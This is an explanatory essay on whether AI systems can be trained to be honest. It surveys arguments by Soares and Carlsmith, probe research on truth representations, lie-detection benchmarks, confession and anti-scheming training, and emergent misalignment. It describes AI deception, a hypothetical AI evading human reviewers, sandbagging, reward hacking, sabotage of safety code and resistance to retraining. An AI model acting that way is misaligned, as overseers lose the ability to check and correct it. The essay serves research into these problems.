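Even choosing words can be difficult when an AI has concepts that people lack. Suppose it measures the vault's security with a single quantity that combines wear in the locks, the guards' habits and rumours among local thieves. When the quantity falls, the AI could say that the vault is "slightly less secure" or that it "has become vulnerable". Both are fair translations, but the owner will ignore the first and respond to the second by hiring more guards. If the AI can foresee this, its choice of words effectively decides whether the guards are hired, and there may be no neutral wording.

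These problems may matter less for a designer who only wants to rule out clear cases, because most people would call the reply about the camera misleading even if they couldn't define the word. The two translations are more worrying, since better examples won't help if people don't know which wording would be honest.

### Why deception is useful

Soares thinks training an AI not to deceive people has a deeper problem, which comes from the world rather than from the concept of deception. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it could probably sometimes do it better by deceiving somebody, however its developers have trained it. An AI that is good at noticing and exploiting useful facts will tend to notice and exploit this one.

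An AI can learn to write falsehoods without anyone planning a deception. Evans and colleagues describe an AI whose owner trains it to write headlines that people click on. It tries various headlines, finds that some false ones get more clicks, and learns to write more like them. The owner may never have considered this possibility, and the AI may only dimly understand what makes a headline false.

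Soares lists three ways to prevent deception, and he sees a serious difficulty with each:

- **Make deception useless to the AI.** The developers would have to give it aims that it could never advance by deceiving them. Soares thinks this would mean solving the whole alignment problem.
- **Keep the AI from noticing that deception is useful.** He compares this to hiding the fact that the Earth is round. An AI that knew some trigonometry could work it out from the lengths of shadows in two cities, as Eratosthenes did in antiquity. The developers can't remove trigonometry without crippling the AI, and if they block one route to a truth, others remain.
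- **Keep the AI from acting on what it notices.** Developers can train an AI to turn away from deceptive plans, but as it learns more abstract ways of thinking, it may find one in which the plan no longer looks like anything it was trained to avoid.

He illustrates the last of these with an invented story in which an AI designing a microbe sends lists of experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought that could lead towards deception. It notices that long lists cause long delays. The delays happen because people are reviewing the lists, but the AI's reasoning stalls whenever it gets close to thinking about the reviewers.

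Another part of the AI, which restarts stalled reasoning, converts the problem into a network of points and links, a format that has worked well for strategy games. Some points represent the operators, and numbers on the links show how carefully each operator tends to check. A search of the network produces a plan to send about a dozen short lists and then the long one on a particular day of the week. The AI has found a way to avoid careful review without having any thought that its training would have blocked. Each step came from a generally useful habit, so training the AI out of those habits would make it worse at other tasks.

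Soares calls the story fanciful, and it is better evidence that a safeguard could fail than that it would fail. Mark Xu, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, wondered why the AI would need such an elaborate detour rather than something more mundane. He also thought most people who hope to make AI non-deceptive want to train it to report its own internal state faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares replied that researchers at major laboratories had suggested to him that penalising deception might be enough. He expected faithful reporting to have a similar problem, because an AI could understand its own reasoning and not care about reporting it.

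If Soares is right, honesty has a problem that diamond-making lacks. A diamond maximiser that finds a cleverer plan makes more diamond, but an AI with some other aim and a limit on lying can use the same cleverness to get around the limit. The argument is weaker for an AI that has little to gain from deception, such as a reporter that only answers questions, though even a reporter gains from deceiving people if its training rewards answers for sounding right. Diamond-making could also lose out to other aims if the AI's motive to make diamonds (a "diamond shard") were only one of many.

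### Can a limit hold under pressure?

Carlsmith accepts that an AI's other aims will give it reasons to get around any limit on its behaviour. For instance, an AI that mustn't break the law will find it harder to make money, so a strong drive to make money will push it to look for loopholes. He thinks the central worry is what alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour, a plan that the limit technically allows but that is as bad as the ones it forbids.

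This makes his comparison with recognising cats less reassuring. An AI with a limit on lying is still maximising a goal other than honesty among the plans that the limit allows. Suppose the limit wrongly allows one deceptive plan in a thousand, at random, and that 10,000 deceptive plans would work better than the best honest one. About ten of them would get through, and the AI would choose one of those. If only five deceptive plans would work better than the best honest one, the chance of any getting through would be about 0.5%.

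An imperfect limit can therefore be nearly useless for an AI with many opportunities to profit from deception and fairly safe for one with few. This is partly why Carlsmith wants developers to combine limits on an AI's motives with restrictions on what it can do. He also notes that an AI with many routes to power might find one that involves no lies. The AI would then have stayed honest, but the result would still be a disaster for the people relying on it.

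The limit also has to matter enough to the AI. Suppose the AI gives a lie a penalty of 1,000 points, on the same scale as its other aims. It will lie whenever it expects to gain more than that. This may never happen in training, because no lie there gains it more than 50 points, but later the AI might become able to gain a million by lying. If the developers make the penalty infinite instead, the AI has to avoid even the tiniest chance of lying, and may say almost nothing. Carlsmith therefore favours a large but finite penalty, which the developers would have to get roughly right. A diamond maximiser has only one goal, so its developers would not have to weigh a penalty against other aims.

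A capable AI might also abandon its limit on lying because the limit conflicts with having one consistent goal. Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will act as if they were maximising a single consistent quantity, because others could exploit them if they didn't. An AI that refuses to lie today to prevent five lies tomorrow doesn't seem to be doing this. Carlsmith replies that the AI's preferences can be consistent at any one time even if they change from day to day, and that any loss from these changes may be too small to matter. He points out that people who want to succeed usually gain more from charm and energy than from making their preferences mathematically coherent.

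A change of ontology could also disrupt an AI's concept of lying, as Carlsmith notes, so honesty has no clear advantage over diamond there.

Honesty can also be harder to keep when an AI builds other AIs. A diamond maximiser would give its successors the same goal, because a successor with a different goal would make fewer diamonds. An AI that merely refuses to lie *now* has no such reason to make its successors honest. It might even build a dishonest one without breaking its own rule, since, as Soares notes, failing to copy the parts of itself that block deception isn't deceptive. Similarly, Evans and colleagues describe how a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely believes what her colleagues know to be false.

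Not caring about future honesty keeps an honest AI from seeking power, but it also gives the AI less reason to preserve its own honesty. Designers could make the AI care whether its successors are honest, but it would then care about an outcome and have a reason to stop its operators from retraining it. Alternatively, they could extend the AI's honesty rule so that it also refuses to build any system without the same rule. This would still be a rule about the AI's own acts, but it would add another definition in which an AI under pressure could look for gaps.

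Carlsmith is optimistic mainly about AI of intermediate ability, where people can still restrict its opportunities for deception and check its work. He hopes such AI could help researchers find safer ways to build its successors. If an AI is smarter than people and has strange motives nobody understands, he thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on it to keep rejecting chances to take power.

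## Do language models hold a general representation of truth?

Honesty would be easier to train into a language model if the model already had one internal signal for "true" that worked in every subject. The model could answer honestly by checking each possible answer against that signal, and developers wouldn't have to train a separate translation for every concept. They could find the signal using questions whose answers they know, then rely on it for questions whose answers they don't.

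But the signal would have to stand for truth, and in most writing truth goes together with other things:

| Statement | True? | Commonly believed? | Said by a reliable speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An atlas says that Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A gossip says that bats are blind | No | Yes | No |
| A leading historian misremembers a date | No | No | Yes |
| A habitual liar correctly says that the diamond has gone, and nobody believes it | Yes | No | No |

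A signal for any of the three properties would give the right result for the atlas, so researchers need cases like the other three to find out which property a model's signal tracks.

### How a probe works

When a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers (successive stages of processing) produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

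p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here *a* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The product w · a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The constant *b* shifts this total, and σ converts the result to a number *p* between 0 and 1, which researchers can read as the probability that the sentence is true. For example, if the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5 and −1, and *b* is 0, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and *p* is about 0.73. Real models have thousands of activations per layer.

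Researchers train the probe on sentences they have labelled true or false, and leave the model itself unchanged. The probe's weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and if the probe is successful, researchers call this a "truth direction".

A common score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but ranks the false ones above the true ones.

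### Searching for truth without labels

People can only label statements they are able to check, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and adjusted the activations to remove the average difference between the two endings. They then looked for a probe whose probabilities for the two statements, p₊ and p₋, added up to 1 and stayed away from 0.5. For each question, the probe's loss (the amount by which it falls short) is

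[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises low confidence. Here is the loss for some possible answers to "Are cats mammals?"

| p₊ ("Yes") | p₋ ("No") | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

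The first two rows have the same loss, but only one is right, so the loss alone cannot determine which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave higher accuracy.

On average, across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. In another test, the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. The model's activations apparently still contained right answers that the model had stopped giving.

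The method's weakness is that other properties can be as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that *any* yes-or-no property of the questions can give a perfect loss. For example, p₊ could be 1 and p₋ could be 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so the loss would be 0. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could read this property from a real model, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

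The researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to 50%, and many of them perfectly detected which word had been added. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion rather than the review. The researchers admit that the probes may only have been noticing whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched an earlier one. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with the consistency loss then repeated her wrong answers about companies, but did well on other topics.

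Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the models did contain the information. But Farquhar and colleagues expect similar problems with better consistency tests, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and each person's beliefs can be consistent.

### From one subject to another

A probe trained on labeled statements can do surprisingly well on a new subject. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), concluded that large enough language models represent the truth of statements linearly, meaning that a linear probe can read it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their figures with those of a classifier given only the wording. Probes trained on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", were 97% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The wording-only classifier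 was 49% accurate, about the same as guessing.

Probes trained only on "larger than" statements did much worse, even on "smaller than" statements, where their accuracy was 7% in a model with 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and 55% in one with 70 billion. A likely reason is that a probe can track whether the first number is bigger instead of whether the statement is true. This gives the right answer for "larger than" statements but the wrong one for nearly all "smaller than" statements. Training on both kinds of statement rules out this shortcut.

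The word "not" can cause a similar reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, trained on statements without "not", failed on the negated versions. The 2026 paper found the same failure in early layers, where probes with near-perfect scores on plain statements had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both well.

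For example, suppose an early layer mainly represents whether "Paris" and "France" belong together. This would match the truth of "Paris is in France" but be the opposite of the truth of "Paris is not in France". *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a remedy from earlier research, which fits one direction for truth and another for whether the statement is negated.

These failures don't rule out a general signal, because they could come from badly chosen examples. But according to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Orgad and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models have several distinct representations of truthfulness rather than a general one. They found that probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between tasks that needed different skills.

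### Models trained to answer wrongly

A harder test is whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model trained to give the wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight existing models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. They trained each one to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular mistake if it mentioned Bob. In one set, Bob accepts a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high, as in 34 + 25 = 69. In another, he thinks a city is in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south.

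The researchers then trained probes using only Alice's prompts. On those prompts the model's output is also the correct answer, so a probe could fit the examples by tracking either. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, probes in the middle layers usually continued to track the correct answer even though the model gave Bob's. Probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as a probe in any other layer, because this rule needs no examples from Bob.

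They measured success by how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a floor, the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the score of a probe trained to give correct answers in Alice's prompts.

The researchers also combined this with a second difficulty, because developers may only be able to label easy questions. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. That is about three-quarters of the gap, but the share varied a lot between subjects:

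| Questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | 92% |
| Is this multiplication right? | 88% |
| Is this addition right? | 81% |
| Is this subtraction right? | 49% |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | 40% |

The figures for two of the other sets were meaningless because the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes. The share, averaged over all methods and subjects, was higher in more capable models. This gives some hope that a truth signal will persist as models become more capable, although the largest model had only 12 billion parameters.

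Probes trained with the consistency loss did worse. They recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. The method was meant to be used on all the questions, including Bob's, but probes trained that way recovered only 15%.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving another, but weaker evidence that it has a *general* representation of truth. Mallen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of question. A probe trained on the hemisphere questions might therefore detect "north" rather than "true", in which case it would be useless for arithmetic.

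The quirky models may not have been dishonest, either. In four of the 12 sets, the question is about what the character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" If Bob always gets such things wrong, "yes" is the correct answer. The models may have been separating the facts from a character's beliefs, which is an ordinary part of understanding a story. A model that hides what it knows for its own purposes could represent the truth differently.

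### Probes and deliberate lies

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a wider range of statements than earlier work, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these generally worked well on the others. This is the best evidence so far for a general signal. However, the statements counted as true included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true only in a novel. A signal that marks both this and a statement of water's boiling point as true may track agreement with the relevant source more than accuracy about the world.

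The same probes almost completely failed on two sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first set, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again after a user claimed relevant expertise and endorsed a particular answer. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model had changed it to agree with the user. Some of these answers may not have been lies. If the user claims to have a doctorate in mathematics, the model has a reason to reconsider, and the probes may have done poorly because the model was partly persuaded.

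In the second set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies, because they went against the user's request. A probe that tracked truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked obedience to that request would score close to 1. The score of 0.55 suggests that the probes weren't reliably tracking either.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the sets together, and it did well on every one. They infer that models have truth directions ranging from some that work in almost every domain to others that work in only one. On this view, a probe trained on one subject fails elsewhere because it has learned a mixture of general and domain-specific directions. But a probe that does well on the pretending set, where true statements count as lies, must be tracking something other than whether a statement is true.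 The researchers also needed labelled examples of each kind of lie to find this direction, and developers won't have labels for lies that nobody can detect.

Training can also change the signal. Probes trained on factual, logical and similar statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on the lies that agreed with users before Llama-3.3-70B's developers turned it into a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. A signal that developers find in one version of a model may therefore be less reliable in the next.

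Larger models don't solve the problem either. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two were probes, one used the model's probabilities for different answers, and one was a separate model that read the first model's written reasoning. All four detectors did work better on more capable models when the prompts led the models to lie.

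Cooney also built 13 models that had learned to hide particular beliefs, and used their written reasoning to check that they held those beliefs. On these models, both probes and the detector based on probabilities did much worse. The detector that read the reasoning reached an accuracy of 82%, where guessing would give 50%, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

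Prompted lies may be easier to detect because the prompt reveals them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript shows that the statement is a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and many of the probes failed. A model playing a flat-earther says something false when it says the Earth is flat, but it isn't lying about what the character believes.

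Even a perfect signal for truth would not work as a lie detector, because it would flag honest mistakes and miss the misleading reply about the vault's camera. *AgentDecept* (2026) points out that deception depends on what the AI observed, what it represented and the context in which it spoke.

### What a model can put into words

Even a model that honestly reports everything it can put into words may leave out information it uses. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations would make the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later, on average over a thousand prompts. This lets them list the words a model is ready to say at any point, including words it never says.

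For instance, when Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

This part of the model accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but it has a disproportionate influence on what the model reports. The researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, then split its representation of the concept in two and replaced each part separately with the matching part of another concept's representation. Replacing the part Claude could put into words, which had only 6–7% of the variation, moved the new concept into its five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

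Another experiment shows that Claude can keep track of something outside this part. Claude continued a passage of text and broke the lines at about the right width, so it must have been keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the list of words. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. When they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where Claude broke the lines when it was continuing the text.

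Encouragingly, asking a question brought the information into a form Claude could report. If this usually happens, people could learn much of the information in a model by asking the right questions. But it might not happen for something with no name in human language, such as the single measure of the vault's security described earlier. The method itself also has trouble with concepts that take more than one word to name.

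Gurnee and colleagues found that the lists could reveal concealed intentions. For example, "secretly" and "trick" appeared inside a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code. They don't claim that monitoring this part of a model is enough to catch every dangerous plan, because a bad habit that training has reinforced often enough might run automatically, as the line breaks do. A model could sincerely deny having such a habit.

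### Truth compared with physical facts

Developers can also probe directly for a physical fact, and the hemisphere questions are a simple example. On these, the best probes recovered nearly all of the gap even when the model gave Bob's answers. But probes did equally well on whether a review was positive, which isn't a physical fact, so this comparison is no evidence that physical facts are easier to find. In the line-length experiment, a model represented a simple physical quantity in one form when it acted and in another when it answered questions, which could be a problem for both goals.

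One advantage of a general truth signal over a signal for a single fact is that developers could find it using statements about arithmetic and geography, then use it to check "This stone is a diamond". That would help them build a diamond-maker as well as an honest AI. If the signal works only for some subjects, this advantage shrinks, and the diamond-maker again benefits from needing only one concept.

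In either case, developers who find a signal still have to make the model act on it. Ying and colleagues tried to improve a model's answers by pushing its activations along the truth directions they had found. Directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers, but the most general direction made its performance slightly worse, so that direction may carry information that the model doesn't use when it answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that what works for detecting deception can differ from what works for controlling it.

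## Does training a model to be honest carry over to new situations?

Developers can reward a model for honesty only where they can tell whether it was honest, but they want it to be honest everywhere, including on questions that nobody can check. To find out whether honesty carries over, researchers need a test that separates lies from mistakes. Otherwise, a model that had only learned more facts would seem more honest.

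### Telling a lie from a mistake

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a fact that people can look up, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt in each example pressures the model to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, such as giving the model private facts and encouraging it to tell the user a different story, or asking it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

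The researchers then ask about the same fact three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another model reduces each reply to a value such as "above 5%", and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. A model that gives a rate of 3% under pressure has lied if its neutral answer was 11.4%, but is honest and mistaken if its neutral answer was also 3%. Dodging the question doesn't count as a lie.

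The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier answer had been honest. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

Of the models that Ren and colleagues listed in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of the examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. The researchers also tested whether the computing power used to train 27 models was related to their accuracy and honesty. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, so models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more.

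Part of that second figure may come from how the score works. A model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. Made-up numbers show the effect:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Has a consistent belief | 50% of examples | 90% of examples |
| Lies when it has one | 40% of the time | 40% of the time |
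| Counts as lying | 20% of examples | 36% of examples |

Both models are equally willing to lie, but the larger one gets a worse score because it has more opportunities. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that scale makes models less honest, and better evidence that scale alone didn't make them more honest, at least among models that are now well out of date. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* announces a new run of the test but gives no results, and notes that only a few of the newer models were released with a MASK score.

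It is also somewhat unclear what a low score means. A model that writes a misleading press release at a user's request doesn't deceive the user, and has arguably put obedience ahead of honesty towards the eventual readers. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the examples rather than checking for it in each reply. They also left out deception by omission, so the misleading but true reply about the vault's camera would pass.

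Simple remedies helped a little. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by about 12 and 9 percentage points. Adjusting the models' internal representations raised the scores by about 7 and 13 points.

### Training models to admit to lies

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) took Claude models that lied in five different situations and tried to make them honest without using any examples from those situations. This imitates the problem developers will have when they can't tell which answers are lies.

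The most successful method tested was fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. In one example, the model acts as a car-repair adviser instructed to downplay dangerous faults. When somebody asks whether it has deceptive instructions, it admits that it does. In another, it has told a driver that a grinding noise is normal, and it confesses when the driver asks whether that was honest. Training on such confessions raised the average honesty rate across the five situations from 27% to 52%. Also prompting the model to be honest raised the rate to 65%.

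The average hides a lot of variation:

| What the model lies about | Result |
|---|---|
| Known facts, when its role gives it a reason to lie (from MASK) | Near or above 80% honest |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions, when the user plans to do harm | Near or above 80% honest |
| A coded instruction that it is secretly following | Near or above 80% honest |
| Solutions to maths problems, unless the prompt contains a password | Recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance |
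| Its hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored | 36% honest after fine-tuning, against 10% with prompting |

The first row is the weakest evidence about new situations, since Wang and colleagues say that some of the training examples resemble MASK. The coded instruction is a better test, because nothing in the honesty training involved the code. The hidden goal produced the worst result, even though the questions ("Do you have any hidden objectives?") were almost the same as in training. Unlike the car-repair adviser, which could read its deceptive instructions in the prompt, this model had to identify something about itself. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well it could identify its own goal, so they can't say what the highest possible score was.

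Three of the five models had learned to lie through earlier fine-tuning, and any further training might have undone that. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned them on computer code, ordinary instructions and web pages instead of confessions. Training on confessions had a clearly greater effect.

A model might have learned to admit deception only when somebody sounds suspicious, which would be a poor kind of honesty because people usually don't know when to be suspicious. The maths problems are some evidence against this possibility, because the model improved on them even though nobody asked about deception. The honesty prompt tells the model that somebody wants complete honesty, so the rise from 52% to 65% is little evidence of how the model behaves when nobody has asked for it.

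The false answers may also not all have been lies. The model with the password had learned to give bad solutions nearly all the time, and may simply have been confused. Wang and colleagues had it write the user's next message. The imagined user called 77% of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of the correct ones. This suggests that the model had only a rough idea of when it was wrong. Cooney found the same problem with many models in earlier studies, whose makers had trained them to say false things without checking that they still believed the opposite.

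Researchers can avoid this problem by studying models whose developers had their own reasons for making them say false things. Marks and Nanda (2026) used Qwen3, a family of Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they seem to have knowledge that their training taught them to suppress.

### Rewarding confession separately

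In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 write a second message after each answer, saying whether it had followed all its instructions and where it had fallen short. They rewarded this message only for honesty, and it had no effect on the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a task could therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting it.

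This removes much of the usual reason for an AI to deceive its trainers. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model both misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess, so it doesn't show how often the model hid its misconduct. A figure of 4% could mean that the model misbehaved in 20% of cases and hid a fifth of them, or that it misbehaved in only 5% and hid four-fifths.

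Whether the model knows it is being tested matters less here than in most studies, because developers could ask for a confession in the same way after every real task. But confessions reveal misconduct only after it happens, and they depend on the model realising that it did something wrong.

### Training against hidden misconduct

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to stop models from taking "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of written principles against deception before acting.

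They then tried the models on 26 sets of tests that differed from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of attempts for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This appears to be the strongest evidence so far that training against deception generalises.

However, the trained models were also more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to make a model more aware of this, it acted covertly less often, and making it less aware had the opposite effect. They concluded that awareness might account for at least part of the improvement. A model that has learned "don't deceive people when this looks like a test" would also do well on 26 sets of tests. Such a model resembles the human simulator, since both have learned to satisfy whoever is checking.

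Developers could also use a lie detector during training and penalise whatever it catches. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that this can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. Deception fell when the detector caught a high proportion of lies, when the model learned from answers collected in advance, and when a penalty kept it close to the original model. These conditions make sense. Suppose an undetected lie scores one point more than an honest answer, and a detected lie scores two points less. If the detector catches a proportion *d* of lies, then lying pays on average only if

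(1 − d) × 1 > d × 2, which means d < 1/3.

A detector that catches half of all lies is good enough by this measure. But if it never catches one kind of lie, training always rewards that kind. A model that can experiment during training may find it, while a model that learns only from answers collected in advance is less likely to.

### Bad behaviour spreads too

In *Emergent Misalignment* (early 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. It also became more deceptive.

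The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class. So the model seems to have learned something from the code about what kind of assistant would write it. Examples of confession might similarly teach a model that it is an honest assistant, and not only that it should confess in cases like those.

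MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in more realistic training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, 2025). A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage the code of a safety-research project in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks, so developers who had only chatted with it could easily have thought they had fixed it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises prevented most of the spread from cheating to other misbehavior, presumably because cheating no longer implied that it was a bad assistant.

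Dishonesty doesn't always spread this far. Wang and colleagues trained models to lie about particular things, then quoted the lies back to them and asked whether the statements were false. The models still identified the lies fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82, so they hadn't learned to defend the lies elsewhere. The researchers take this as some evidence that coherent deception may not arise easily by default, though they hadn't tried very hard to produce it.

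In the same study, researchers tried to give a model an honest mode, separate from its normal way of answering. This unintentionally made its normal answers more honest too, but the model still told some lies in the honest mode.

There is not yet good evidence on whether honesty or bad behavior spreads more readily. Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples, and it then gave bad answers to about a fifth of the selected questions. Wang and colleagues started from about 10,000 deceptive instructions and raised honesty by 25 percentage points. These results are hard to compare because Betley's group began with a well-behaved model, Wang's group began with models selected or trained for lying, and the two groups measured different things. OpenAI researchers also found, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore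 a model that had begun to misbehave in the way Betley's did.

Even if honesty and dishonesty carry over to new situations equally well, they might not be equally common in training. Developers write examples of honesty on purpose, but they can also train a model to be dishonest by accident whenever a false report earns a good score.

### Can a weaker teacher produce an honest student?

All these studies rely on people or other models to recognise honest behaviour in the training examples. As models surpass their teachers, more of those examples will contain errors.

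In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied a version of this problem by using a small language model to teach GPT-4, a far more capable one. The small model labelled examples, sometimes wrongly, and GPT-4 learned from those labels. The researchers then measured how much of the gap GPT-4 closed between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 would reach with correct labels, much as Mallen and colleagues did for probes. If the small model scores 60%, GPT-4 scores 75% after learning from it, and GPT-4 would score 90% with correct labels, then GPT-4 has closed half the gap.

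GPT-4 consistently did better than its teacher. If it had copied its teacher perfectly, the share would have been zero. With an extra term in the training score that favored GPT-4's own confident answers, the share was nearly 80% on a range of language tasks, but it was much lower when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer.

This was encouraging for anyone hoping that training would produce a direct translator, because the student recovered correct answers that its teacher didn't have. But GPT-4 probably hadn't already learned to predict a small language model's mistakes, whereas it had learned a lot about human ones, so a human teacher would be easier to imitate. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this difference. The tasks were also about getting answers right, so they didn't test what happens when the student has a reason to lie.

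Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on the hard questions, which suggests that developers may need fewer labels for hard cases than they feared. Wang and colleagues tested whether training a model to be honest where people can check its answers also reduces lies that they can't check. So far, much of the honesty has carried over, but it has carried over least to questions about the model's own goals, where people would most like to rely on the answers.

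### What developers report about the strongest models

Developers now test for deception before releasing a model and publish the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released that September, with its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

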